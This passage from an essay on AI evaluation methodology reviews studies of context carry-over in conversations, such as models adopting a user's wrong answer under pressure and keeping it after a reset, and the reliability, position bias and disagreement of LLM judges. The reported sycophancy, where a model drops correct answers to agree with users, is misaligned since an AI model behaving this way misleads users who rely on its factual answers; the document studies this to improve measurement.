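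Taking a reading also changes the conversation, because it adds an answer that may make the model's later answers more consistent with it. Unlike the technician, the evaluator can avoid this by copying the transcript, asking the question in the copy, recording the answer and discarding the copy. The original then contains the user's claims but none of the model's answers to the question.

### Pressure applied and withdrawn

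In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) ran something close to this test on seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. He used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. For each question, he picked one wrong answer at random in advance. The user first said that this answer might be right, then that she was pretty sure of it, then that it was definitely correct, asking the question again each time. Next she suggested that the model might ignore her preference. Finally, she told it to reset the conversation, ignore her preference completely and answer from factual knowledge.

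Shnaidman read the probability of each option letter directly from the model, so the final reading involves no random sampling. The hysteresis gap is the probability of the user's wrong answer after the reset minus its probability in a clean conversation, where the user only asks the question. The table shows the average probability of the user's wrong answer for five of the fourteen combinations of model and question set.

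| Model and questions | Clean | Under pressure | After reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 9.1% | 92.5% | 72.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 9.1% | 91.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 8.4% | 95.7% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 9.6% | 92.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 12.6% | 85.2% | 6.8% |

The average gap over all fourteen model-benchmark pairs was 30 points. It was 43 points on MMLU-Pro, where every model had a clear gap, and 18 on TruthfulQA, where four of the seven models ended within 6 points of their clean value. The larger gaps are far too big to be noise. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU-Pro, for example, the 95% interval is 60 to 67 points.

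This is only one point on a hysteresis loop. The user raises the pressure in three steps but withdraws it by request, without going back through "pretty sure" and "might be", so zero is the only level of pressure with two readings. The corresponding quantity in a magnet is remanence, the magnetism that remains when the external magnetic field has returned to zero.

Two control experiments support the finding. The reset message is worded differently from the clean question, but without earlier pressure it changed the probability of the wrong answer by only 0.2 points. Neutral conversations of the same length changed it by 0.7 points. A third control is less reassuring than Shnaidman suggests. One earlier sentence saying that some people mention the wrong answer, with no user supporting it, produced a gap of 16.5 points. That is more than half the effect of three rounds of insistence, so having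 the wrong answer in the conversation probably explains a good part of that effect.

Shnaidman then compared ways of undoing the damage. A combination counted as recovered only if, on average, the wrong answer's probability was within 2.5 points of its clean value and accuracy was at most 1 point lower. It also had to meet three limits on the probability of the right answer and on how concentrated the probabilities were.

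| Attempted repair | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|
| User asks for a reset | 2 of 14 |
| User says she was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| System instruction to ignore unsupported claims | 2 of 14 |
| Model told to check the facts first | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary replaces the history | 11 of 14 |
| Task restated, with user claims excluded | 12 of 14 |
| History deleted | 14 of 14 |

The standard is strict, so the twelve of the 14 combinations that failed it did not necessarily stay on the wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, misses the 2.5-point limit on TruthfulQA because the wrong answer became less likely than in a clean conversation. The result in the last row was certain in advance, because deleting the history makes the prompt identical to the clean one.

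In five combinations with large gaps, deleting the strongest of the three claims lowered the average gap from 46 points to 41, and deleting the two strongest lowered it to 28. The gap fell to zero only when all three were deleted. A mild suggestion that the user has since withdrawn can therefore still substantially affect these models.

Shnaidman also tested whether a model was repeating the answer or only its letter. After the pressure and the reset, Shnaidman reordered the options, so the wrong answer usually had a new letter. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only model in this test, picked the old letter 22.8% of the time on TruthfulQA, against 22.4% expected by chance. It picked the earlier wrong answer under its new letter 54.8% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, it picked the old letter 11.8% of the time, against 11.1% expected by chance, and the old answer 59.8% of the time.

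The model was therefore following the content of the answer. The unchanged letter still seems to have helped, because the model followed the wrong answer on 73% of TruthfulQA questions and 81% of MMLU-Pro questions before the shuffle. This model is the smallest of the seven and has one of the largest gaps, so the others may behave differently.

Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the user's pressure from the model's tendency to agree with its own earlier answers, since both stay in the transcript. Asking the questions only in copies of the conversation that are then discarded would separate them. The models tested are also small and much less capable than current ones. Size helped somewhat within the Qwen family, where the gap on MMLU-Pro fell from 63 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 26 at 7 billion, but it was 27 at 14 billion.

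### A rising share of "no"

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied what happens when a model judges many items in one conversation. In one experiment, three models answered 21 yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production or a meal was a healthy choice. The items ran in a fixed order: seven clear cases of "yes", then seven ambiguous cases, then seven clear cases of "no". The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fifteenth item.

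A perfect judge with no memory would produce almost the same curve, because the fifteenth item is the first clear "no". Temkit concedes this in an appendix, after first describing the curve as the result of the model's own answers creating an increasingly biased context. The comparison with separate conversations also gives little sign that bias builds up. The average score in the fixed order differed by only 1.5 points from the average when the same items were asked alone. This difference was not significant, although shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

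The only other order in the experiment mixed the expected "yes" and "no" items. Nobody ran the items in reverse, which would have been more useful. The eleventh item would follow ten others in either direction, but most of those would be clear "yes" items in one direction and clear "no" items in the other. If the model judged the eleventh item differently in the two runs, the earlier items would be the likely cause. A full sweep would go from "yes" to "no" and back within one conversation, using closely matched items on the return so that the model could not just repeat its earlier answers.

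Temkit's main experiment placed 5 to 50 questions with ready-made answers before each test item, for twelve models. The paper reports an average shift of about 5 points and interprets it as a pull towards "no", but its own formula implies a pull towards "yes". The score is the change in the share of a target answer, which is "no" after a mostly negative or balanced history and "yes" after a mostly positive one. The averages were −11.3 points after mostly negative histories, −10.1 after balanced ones and +5.3 after mostly positive ones, so "yes" became more common in all three cases, most of all after mostly negative histories. The paper's examples and its measurements of token probabilities agree with the formula. One possible reason is that the ready-made answers were correct, so they showed the model what standard to apply. Without them, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of only 13%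 on the code questions.

In another of Temkit's results, two models scored −36 points when five negative answers came before 45 balanced ones, and −39 when they came after. The same models scored −30 and −45 on the same items after 50 balanced turns, an average of about −38. The five negative answers therefore had no detectable effect, so their position could hardly have mattered, and the similar scores don't show that early turns have a lasting effect.

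### Carry-over without a return

Other studies compare a model before and after a conversation, or look for patterns in a series of answers. They can show that earlier turns affect later answers, but not what happens when the condition is reversed.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave models one piece per turn. Scores were 39% lower on average than when models received the full instruction at once. Scores stayed close to the original when a single prompt contained all the pieces, so most of the loss came from spreading them over several turns. Models often attempted an answer too early and then relied on it. This is strong evidence that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, but the amount of information only increases during the conversation, so the experiment never takes a second reading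 at the same level.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured whether a behaviour tends to persist from one answer to the next. They looked at factual errors, refusals and sycophancy in conversations made of similar questions, and added two probabilities:

T = P(behaviour now | behaviour last time) + P(no behaviour now | no behaviour last time)

If the previous answer makes no difference, the two probabilities add up to 1. Any excess over 1 is how much more likely the behaviour is when it also occurred last time than when it did not. The sum averaged 1.31 across three open-weight models and six datasets, an excess of 31 percentage points. Refusals were the most persistent, at nearly 1.6, and factual errors the least, at about 1.1.

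Similar questions can produce this pattern even if the conversation has no influence. A model that knows little about opera will probably get two opera questions in a row wrong, even if it answers them in separate conversations. Simhi and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when they shuffled the topics. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent context, but shuffling also separates similar questions, which could explain the result too.

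They dealt with this problem in a smaller experiment on one Llama model, which compared answers to the same question after different previous behaviour. The sums average about 1.10, and those for refusals are 1.17 and 1.05. The models and selection of questions differ from those in the main experiment, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that real carry-over is nearer 10 points than 31. GPT-5 had sums between 1.02 and 1.23 and Claude Opus 4.5 between 0.99 and 1.40, but those tests didn't include the check on similar questions or the refusal datasets.

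*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a long series of reading and yes-or-no questions in one conversation. It fitted the results with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that an unobserved state affects each result and sometimes changes between tasks. The fitted model had three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. Each state had a 94% to 98% chance of continuing from one task to the next, and the most persistent would last about 45 tasks on average.

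This looks like a model that has good and bad spells, but the evidence for the states is weak. Allowing three states instead of one raised the probability that the fitted statistical model gave to the later, unseen results by only about 24% in total, which is tiny for a whole series of results. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also report a wider error range with three states, and take this as a sign that methods that assume independent results are overconfident. But when they shuffled the results at random, which removes any dependence on order, the range grew slightly, from 21.8 points to 22.8. The extra width must therefore come mainly from the more complicated statistical model. Running the same tasks in separate conversations would be a more direct test.

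Opinions can change much more than factual answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models chose between two positions, took part in another task and then faced the same choice again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political issues. Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to an argument. Testing for hysteresis would also require presenting equally strong arguments for the original position and checking whether the model returned to it.

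Carry-over can also make results more repeatable. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-statement personality questionnaire, either with each statement in a separate conversation or with all of them in one. When they varied the sampling temperature, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same rating in all three runs to 41% of the statements in separate conversations and 72% in a single conversation. The single conversation also shifted its ratings away from those it gave in separate ones. Judging the questionnaire by repeatability alone would therefore favor the single conversation, even though each rating there partly reflects the ratings before it. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B were also sensitive to the order of the statements.

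### What counts as the input

In the invented sweep, the user's message at level 1 is the same both times, but it follows one earlier exchange on the way up and five on the way down. Geng and colleagues write this kind of shift as a change from p(y | x) to p(y | x, c), where x is the latest message, c is the conversation before it and y is the answer.

The gap between the two readings at level 1 is hysteresis if the input is x alone, because both readings then have the same input. If the input is x and c together, the inputs differ and there is no hysteresis. An ordinary call retains nothing from earlier ones, so the same text sent to the same weights with the same settings gives the same distribution of answers, apart from small rounding differences.

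An evaluator can check this by saving the transcript from the falling half of the sweep and sending it in a new call or from another account. The answers should have the same distribution as before. Servers often cache intermediate values from earlier turns to save time, but they calculate those values from the same text, so the cache adds no independent memory.

Counting the whole conversation as a model's input doesn't show that models can't have hysteresis, because the same reasoning would rule it out in magnets. A piece of iron that starts unmagnetised and goes through the same sequence of fields ends up with very nearly the same magnetism every time, so it would have no hysteresis if we counted the whole sequence as the input. Engineers count only the present field because they want the reading to depend on that alone, and because someone who picks up a magnet usually doesn't know its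 history.

The choice is harder for a conversation, since people often want the answer to depend on earlier turns. A user who writes "make it shorter" needs the model to know what "it" is. On a factual question, a claim that the user has withdrawn should not affect the answer, so it is reasonable to treat the latest question as the input and Shnaidman's gap as an error. But a user who goes from "certain" to "might be" has probably found a reason to doubt her answer, whereas one who starts with "might be" has given no such sign. A sensible listener could respond differently to the two, so part of the gap in a two-way sweep might be justified, unlike the gap in a pressure sensor, which is always an error.

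The more practical difference from a magnet is where the history is stored. A magnet holds it in the alignment of microscopic regions of the metal. Erasing it requires heating the magnet or exposing it to an alternating field that slowly weakens, and neither process reveals what the history was. A conversation's history is in its transcript, which an evaluator can read line by line. The evaluator can also delete one sentence and measure the effect, as Shnaidman did with the pressure turns. "Hysteresis" therefore fairly describes how a chatbot may seem to someone who reads only the latest message. For the model itself, "dependence on context" is more accurate, and it makes clear that the remedy is to change the context.

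Most benchmarks avoid the problem by running each item in a new conversation. When an item is a long conversation or an agent's task, the effect of earlier steps is part of the performance the benchmark measures.

### Adding a memory

Engineers can give a model-based system a state of its own, outside the conversation. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, added an artificial mood to a 7-billion-parameter model. After each turn, a simple program estimated the emotional tone of the exchange and updated three numbers, which then went into the next prompt as an instruction about tone. The update rule gave the mood momentum:

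new change = μ × last change + (1 − μ) × (latest tone − mood)

new mood = mood + new change

Suppose μ is 0.8, the mood starts at 0 and the tone drops to −1 for three turns. The mood falls to −0.20, −0.52 and −0.87. If the tone then returns to 0, the mood falls once more, to −0.98, before it starts to recover. The mood is therefore 0 before the hostility and −0.98 on the first turn after it, although the tone is 0 both times.

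In a 25-turn dialogue that turned hostile and then friendly, Subaharan measured hysteresis as the area between the falling and recovering parts of the mood curve. The area was 4.36 without momentum, 6.85 with momentum μ = 0.8 and 21.19 with μ = 0.95. The version with no stored mood had zero hysteresis by construction, so that result is not evidence about language models.

The other figures are also weak evidence of hysteresis in the engineering sense. The area compares the two halves of the curve by the time since each began, not at equal levels of hostility, so a dialogue that turns friendly faster than it turned hostile can produce an area even when the mood has no memory. In the version without momentum, the mood is the previous turn's tone. The measurements also describe the added mood, not changes in the model's answers. The study does show that designers can give an agent as much inertia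 as they like. With μ at 0.95, the mood never became positive again within the 25 turns.

What the software keeps from a long conversation has a similar effect. Kaplanski inserted text into the loops of GPT-4o mini and checked whether each loop ended outside its original group. When the software kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs ended outside it after a 400-token insertion. When the software kept everything, the share passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75% to 80% at 1,500. Some of these runs might have moved anyway, given how often undisturbed runs diverge. But the model was the same in both cases, so recovery depended partly on the software around it. A loop that discards old text can recover because the inserted text eventually drops out of the prompt.

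Summarising the history, as OpenAI's harness did on ARC-AGI-3, falls between keeping it and discarding it. Shnaidman's neutral summary restored 11 of 14 combinations, but it was a fixed text that left out the user's claim. If a model writes the summary, it could keep the claim but omit the user's withdrawal of it.

Products with persistent memory are more like a magnet. Suppose a user argues for a wrong answer on Monday and the product saves a note about it. On Tuesday she starts a new conversation and asks the question in the same words as a new user, but the product adds the note to her prompt, so she may get a different answer. Deleting Monday's conversation may not delete the note. The company can see that the two prompts differ, but an outside evaluator who sees only the conversation can't, so to the evaluator the product has a hidden state. A system that updated its weights after every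 conversation would be even more like a magnet, because even the company couldn't easily find or remove the effect of one conversation.

To test a product that saves notes between conversations, an evaluator could ask a question in one conversation, apply pressure in a second and withdraw it in steps, then delete the second conversation and ask the question again in a third. Repeating the test with the memory feature turned off would show whether the saved notes caused any difference. Keeping memory off throughout is simpler for an ordinary benchmark, but the score then describes the product without a feature that its users may have turned on.

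## How steady is the reading when another model does the marking?

Of everything in AI evaluation, a judge model is the most like a pressure sensor. It takes in an answer and gives a mark. The answer is a stored text that doesn't change between readings, so any scatter in its marks must come from the judge. An evaluator can also write answers with errors of a known size, much as a technician sets a known pressure.

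Depending on the harness, a judge scores a single answer, chooses between two, or ranks a longer list.

### An audit with thresholds fixed in advance

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set out to test whether a model judge can predict from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right. They preregistered the study, fixing its thresholds before collecting the data. The judge first had to agree with itself, but it failed this check twice, so they never tested their original question.

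In the first test, GPT-4o mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge, Qwen3.7-plus at a temperature of zero, read a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a solution and answered with one letter, A or B. The reading was the probability it gave to the letter that meant "correct". In an earlier version, swapping the meanings of the letters tended to reverse the ranking of the solutions (median rank correlation −0.63), so Zhu and Zhang asked each question with both assignments of the letters and averaged the results.

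When they repeated a tenth of the measurements, the median change in a reading was 0.0067 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within their limit of 0.03. But the median rank correlation between the first and second orderings of the four solutions was 0.400, well below the 0.90 they required.

The rankings were unsteady even though the readings were steady, because the four readings were usually almost equal. The highest and lowest were typically 0.011 apart, and the two closest were 0.0000000003 apart, about one twenty-millionth of the typical change on repeating. In 12 of the 32 groups, at least two readings were exactly tied. Averaging more readings would not have helped much. In a simulation with up to 748,000 calls to the judge, none of 500 attempts reached 0.90.

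The near-ties came from the choice of tasks, because on 84% of the problems the four solutions were all right or all wrong. The threshold, a median correlation of 0.90, was also stricter than it looks. Swapping two neighbours among four untied solutions lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so reaching that median requires exactly the same order in more than half of the groups. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that a judge marking clearly different answers would not necessarily fail this badly.

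In the second test, the judge ranked ten solutions in a single reply. The next day, Zhu and Zhang resent the same 100 requests, byte for byte. The judge gave exactly the same ranking 78 times, below the threshold of 99. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbouring solutions. The top solution stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. The study was preregistered, and Zhu and Zhang had rightly ruled out switching to one of these more lenient measures afterwards. Still, someone who uses a judge only to pick the best answer would care most about how often the top solution stayed the same.

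### Later the same day, elsewhere and under load

Zhu and Zhang first described the second failure as overnight drift. To check, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement between two runs was 80.5% on the same day and 80.0% on different days. Over five further days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. The judge varied about as much within a day as overnight, so the failure was poor repeatability, not drift. On the least steady of the five later days, agreement between runs was 78%, with no advance sign that the day would be less steady.

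Three other providers showed the same problem. Median same-day agreement was 88% for a DeepSeek model, 85% for an OpenAI model, 78% for Qwen and 74% for a Mistral model. Each provider ran a different model, so the figures don't show whose servers are steadier.

They also tested an open-weight judge on a dedicated server, using kernels designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. With no other traffic, two runs agreed on 98.7% of rankings. With eight other streams of requests, agreement fell to 89.3%, an 8.4-fold rise in disagreement. These figures exclude malformed rankings. If those count as disagreements, disagreement rose from 7.2% to 17%, a factor of 2.4. The test shows that load can cause as much instability as the commercial services showed, even with these kernels, but it does not show that load caused the instability in those services. It covered only one model and one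 server.

The last follow-up came closest to a calibration, because each set contained one correct solution and nine with a planted arithmetic slip of known size. Across 3,060 comparisons, the judge ranked the correct solution above a faulty one about 88% of the time. For four of the five kinds of slip, larger errors were no easier to detect than small ones, so the rankings did not measure how wrong a solution was. With the largest off-by-one errors, the judge preferred the correct solution in only a third of 36 comparisons.

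### How much this matters on a full benchmark

On a large benchmark, most of this noise averages out. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judge models mark the same stored answers from ten models ten times, at a temperature of zero. One of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard, has 500 user requests, and the judge compares each model's answer with a reference answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge on Arena-Hard, verdicts differed between two runs on 4.9% of comparisons, but the top one, top three and top five models were the same in every run.

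If two runs differ on 4.9% of verdicts, the run-to-run variance of a single verdict is at most half of that, or 0.0245. The standard deviation of a win rate over 500 requests is then at most √(0.0245/500), or 0.7 percentage points. This variation is too small to reorder models whose win rates are several points apart.

Among the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts. Two Claude Sonnet models were much noisier, and their top three or top five had different members in about half of the pairs of runs. All these rates may be too low, because a server can return a stored copy of its earlier reply. A separate study of judges, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), found that 99.8% of its repeats were at first such copies, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

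Changing the judge affected the results more than rerunning the same judge. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, although a length limit that cut off some answers may have contributed to the disagreement.

### Why more items can't settle a disagreement between judges

Anand measured disagreement between judges with generalizability theory, the method of splitting variation into its sources. On the benchmarks that people already use, 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompts each, answered the same requests, and nine judges scored every answer from 0 to 5, three times. A score is the sum of several parts:

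score = overall average + system + item + judge + (system × item) + (system × judge) + (item × judge) + remainder

If we compare two systems on the same items with the same judges, the effects of hard items and harsh judges cancel, as in any paired comparison, and only the terms specific to a system remain. With I items, J judges and one run, the error variance of a system's average score is

σ²(system × item)/I + σ²(system × judge)/J + σ²(remainder)/(I × J)

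The middle term doesn't contain I. If a judge adds 0.3 points to each of a system's answers for their chatty style, the average is 0.3 points too high whether there are 30 answers or 30,000.

The smallest difference between two systems that is significant at the 95% level is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). Anand's results for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations scored by judges, imply variances of about 0.286, 0.029 and 0.384 for the three terms. These give the following thresholds on the 0–5 scale.

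| Items | Judges | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.63 points |
| 80 | 1 | 0.54 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.47 points |
| 80 | 2 | 0.40 points |
| 80 | 5 | 0.28 points |

A second judge therefore helps more than any number of extra items.

The same term limits reliability, as measured by the coefficient G that Gringras estimated for safety scores. With one judge and unlimited items, G can't exceed

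σ²(system)/(σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

This ceiling is 0.60 for MT-Bench with all nine judges, below the conventional target of 0.8. But the nine included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge, accessed through a different provider. With the six current judges, the ceiling is 0.80 for MT-Bench and between 0.83 and 0.93 for the other three sets of items. Better instructions also help. On matched data, using MT-Bench's own scoring prompt, 1–10 scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 without extra calls.

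Anand also collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all smaller than the threshold of 0.54. That is a reason for caution, but the comparison is probably too harsh, because the formula treats the two systems as unrelated, whereas many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. If a judge overrates one for its style, it will probably overrate the other too, and that part of the error cancels.

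Whether the system × judge term is an error depends on what is being measured. If a company claims only that a particular judge prefers its new model, the judge's preferences are part of what it is measuring. They become a source of error when the company claims that the new model gives better answers.

### Asking for a choice between answers

In the title of the paper, Anand recommends asking which of two answers is better instead of how good each one is. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared the answers of 12 systems with those of GPT-4o mini on 24 items, with each pair shown in both orders. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.

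This result needs careful reading because the systems' win rates ran from 10% to 87%, and a judge can make sizeable errors and still rank such different systems correctly. The system × judge variance was 0.0011, so even with unlimited items the threshold for telling two systems apart is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or about 9 percentage points of win rate. With 805 items, as in the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, Anand reports a threshold of 9.8 points and attributes it to the limited number of items, but the variances suggest that nearly all of it comes from disagreement between judges. The estimate is rough because it rests on 11 systems with complete data, but a single judge does not seem to be enough to separate two closely matched systems.

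Choosing still worked much better than scoring. When judges chose, the standard deviation of their system-specific errors was about 12% of that between systems, compared with about 50% when the six current judges gave scores on MT-Bench. The two experiments used different systems, so the true advantage of choosing could be smaller.

A model judge may be easier to mislead when it chooses between two answers than when it scores each one separately, even if its choices are more consistent. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested this by adding superficial features that make a judge favour an answer without making the answer better. These features reversed about 35% of choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores.

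### Which answer came first

A judge that compares two answers may pick an answer more often when it comes first. In Anand's experiment, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first rather than second. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so an evaluator who always shows the new system first could produce an improvement of that size from position alone. The advantage also varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one, so subtracting a constant would not correct for it.

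Other judges prefer the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed three judges pairs of summaries from the SummEval dataset, with each pair in both orders. The table shows the number of pairs for which a judge picked the same position both times, and so contradicted itself.

| Judge | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 273 |
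| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 |

The direction of position bias can change even for a single judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small, but it suggests that an evaluator can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use the result to correct for it on another.

Ordinary noise can also change a verdict when the answers are swapped. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore measured separately how often a judge repeats its verdict when the order is unchanged and how often it gives the same verdict after a swap. They tested 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations.

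Position matters most when the answers are nearly equal, because a small advantage can then decide the outcome. In April 2026, @LechMazur announced a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, in both orders. Among pairs that got a clear verdict both times, the median judge switched to the other version in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. A judge picking at random would switch half the time, so the median is close to guessing, while 66% points to a preference for one position. When the answers differ clearly, the bias may not affect the result. In a pilot study, Ayyagari compared a Gemini model with a weaker version, and the same model won every run in both orders.

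More accurate judges also seem to change their verdicts less often after a swap. Across eight judges, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts, though on only one dataset.

### Training a judge to ignore order

Some systems give a model several documents or answers in one prompt and ask for a score for each. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied what happens when software then keeps everything above a cut-off score. They compared five ways of training such a scorer that were almost equal on a standard measure of ranking quality. When they shuffled the documents, the sets that the software kept overlapped by only 66% with the least stable method and 84% with the most stable one. (The overlap is the number of documents in both sets divided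 by the number in either.)

The most stable method was their own. During training, the model scores the same documents in two random orders. The training penalises it for two things, the distance between its scores and a set of target scores, and the difference between its scores in the two orders:

penalty = average (score − target)² + λ × average variance between orders

The constant λ sets the weight given to consistency. Without the first term, the model becomes consistent but useless, because it can satisfy the second term perfectly by giving every document the same score.

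On documents, one pass through the trained scorer was steadier than averaging ten orders with the untrained model, which gave an overlap of 71%. The results were weaker on the task most like judging, where the scorer rates four answers to a request and the software picks a preferred and a rejected one. Shuffling the answers changed that pair 88% of the time with the untrained model and 66% with the trained one. Averaging ten orders did slightly better, at 64%. The training method also requires access to the model's weights, so an evaluator can't apply it to a closed commercial judge.

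### What each remedy removes

The simplest remedy for position bias is to average over both orders, as with answer options. This cancels the advantage even if it differs between systems, but it requires twice as many judgements. Randomising the order for each item requires no extra judgements but leaves more noise. Only about 16% of the papers that Anand audited controlled the order.

Swapping the order of the answers does not make the judge more accurate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when a swap changes the preferred answer, one verdict is right and the other wrong. Average accuracy on those pairs is therefore 50% with or without the swap. The paper tries to predict which verdicts a swap would change, using the judge's internal values during the first reading. If the predictions were good enough, an evaluator could swap only the doubtful pairs.

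Using several judges reduces the system × judge error, which is beyond the reach of swapping and extra items. Anand checked that averaging two or three judges reduces this variance about as much as the formula predicts. But judges also make the same mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, so a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Asking the same judge again adds even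 less. The votes of repeated Qwen3 judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

These results are consistent with Anand's because the system × judge term captures only disagreement between judges. If every judge prefers long answers, they all give a wordy system a higher score, and the excess is counted as a real difference between systems. On the public benchmarks, answer length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variation between systems. A larger panel would reproduce that part of the score more precisely, whether or not the longer answers were better.

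A panel is also better at ranking than at giving absolute scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. When the seven models' scores were averaged, the rankings of the calls met a reliability target of 0.80 on ten measures, but the score levels met it on only five. Comparing two systems with the same panel is therefore more reliable than using a fixed pass mark after replacing some of the judges.

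Only an outside reference can reveal an error that all the judges share, and for most open-ended answers that means human marks. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a method that combines a few human marks with many from a judge. In its simplest form, the estimate is

judge's average on all answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the answers people marked

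Suppose a judge model passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People mark a random 200 of them and pass 74%, while the judge passes 82% of the same 200. Subtracting that 8-point difference from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%. If the judge and the people disagree on 16% of the 200, the standard error is about 2.8 points, compared with 3.1 for the 200 human marks alone. The 10,000 judge marks add as much precision as about 45 more human marks. The correction removes the judge's bias, but it saves much human work only if the judge rarely disagrees with people.

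The people have to mark a random sample, and their marks have to be good. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example in which a judge's marks showed no difference between two versions of a writing assistant on 60 items. Correcting the judge's length bias with human marks showed that the new version was better. The bias affected the two versions differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that because bias can differ between models, a correction measured on one may not hold for another. The human sample therefore needs answers from both of the versions being compared.

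Human marks are also noisy. On SummEval, the ratio of system-specific disagreement between raters to real differences between systems was 0.34 for experts, 0.67 for crowd workers and 0.07 to 0.13 for judge models. The judge models agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they agreed less well with the experts. When Anand increased the numbers from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items, reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' average rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

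## What would a data sheet for a benchmark say?

Most lines on a pressure sensor's data sheet have a counterpart for a benchmark. An evaluator can fill in nearly all of them by running the benchmark many times and changing one thing at a time. The sheet below describes an imaginary benchmark of 500 science questions with four options each, taken by a model that scores 80%. The figures for repeatability and resolution come from the earlier 500-item example, and the others are illustrative. A run is one attempt at all 500 questions. The last column leaves out runs already counted on another line.

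| Line | Entry | Experiment | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Accuracy on science questions like these, one attempt each, no tools | None (a written definition) | 0 |
| Operating conditions | Model version, provider, harness version, prompt, temperature, token limit | None (a record of settings) | 0 |
| Repeatability | Standard deviation 1.0 point, repeatability limit 2.8 points | Ten runs with nothing changed | 10 |
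| Reproducibility across harnesses | Standard deviation 1.5 points | Two runs through each of four other harnesses | 8 |
| Usable range | Scores of 40% to 95% | One run of each of ten other models, and an expert check of the answer key | 10 |
| Resolution | 4.0 points between two models, one run each | Item-by-item comparison of models already run | 0 |
| Order sensitivity | Score moves by 1 point, 20% of answers change | Three more rotations of the options | 3 |
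| Carry-over | None between questions | None (each question starts a new conversation, with memory off) | 0 |
| Date of last check | 1 December 2026 | One run of a stored open-weight model | 1 |

Completing the data sheet takes 32 runs, or 16,000 answers. Unlike a sensor's data sheet, it has to include the model's name, because repeatability and order sensitivity differ between models.

A benchmark whose items are conversations also needs a two-way sweep for the carry-over line. With 100 questions, seven steps and a control group of the same size, the sweep takes 1,400 answers, or just under three runs, and the evaluator has to do it at least twice to measure the scatter. If a judge model marks the answers, the sheet also needs a line for the judge. Marking stored answers again takes fairly little compute, since the model being tested doesn't have to produce new ones.

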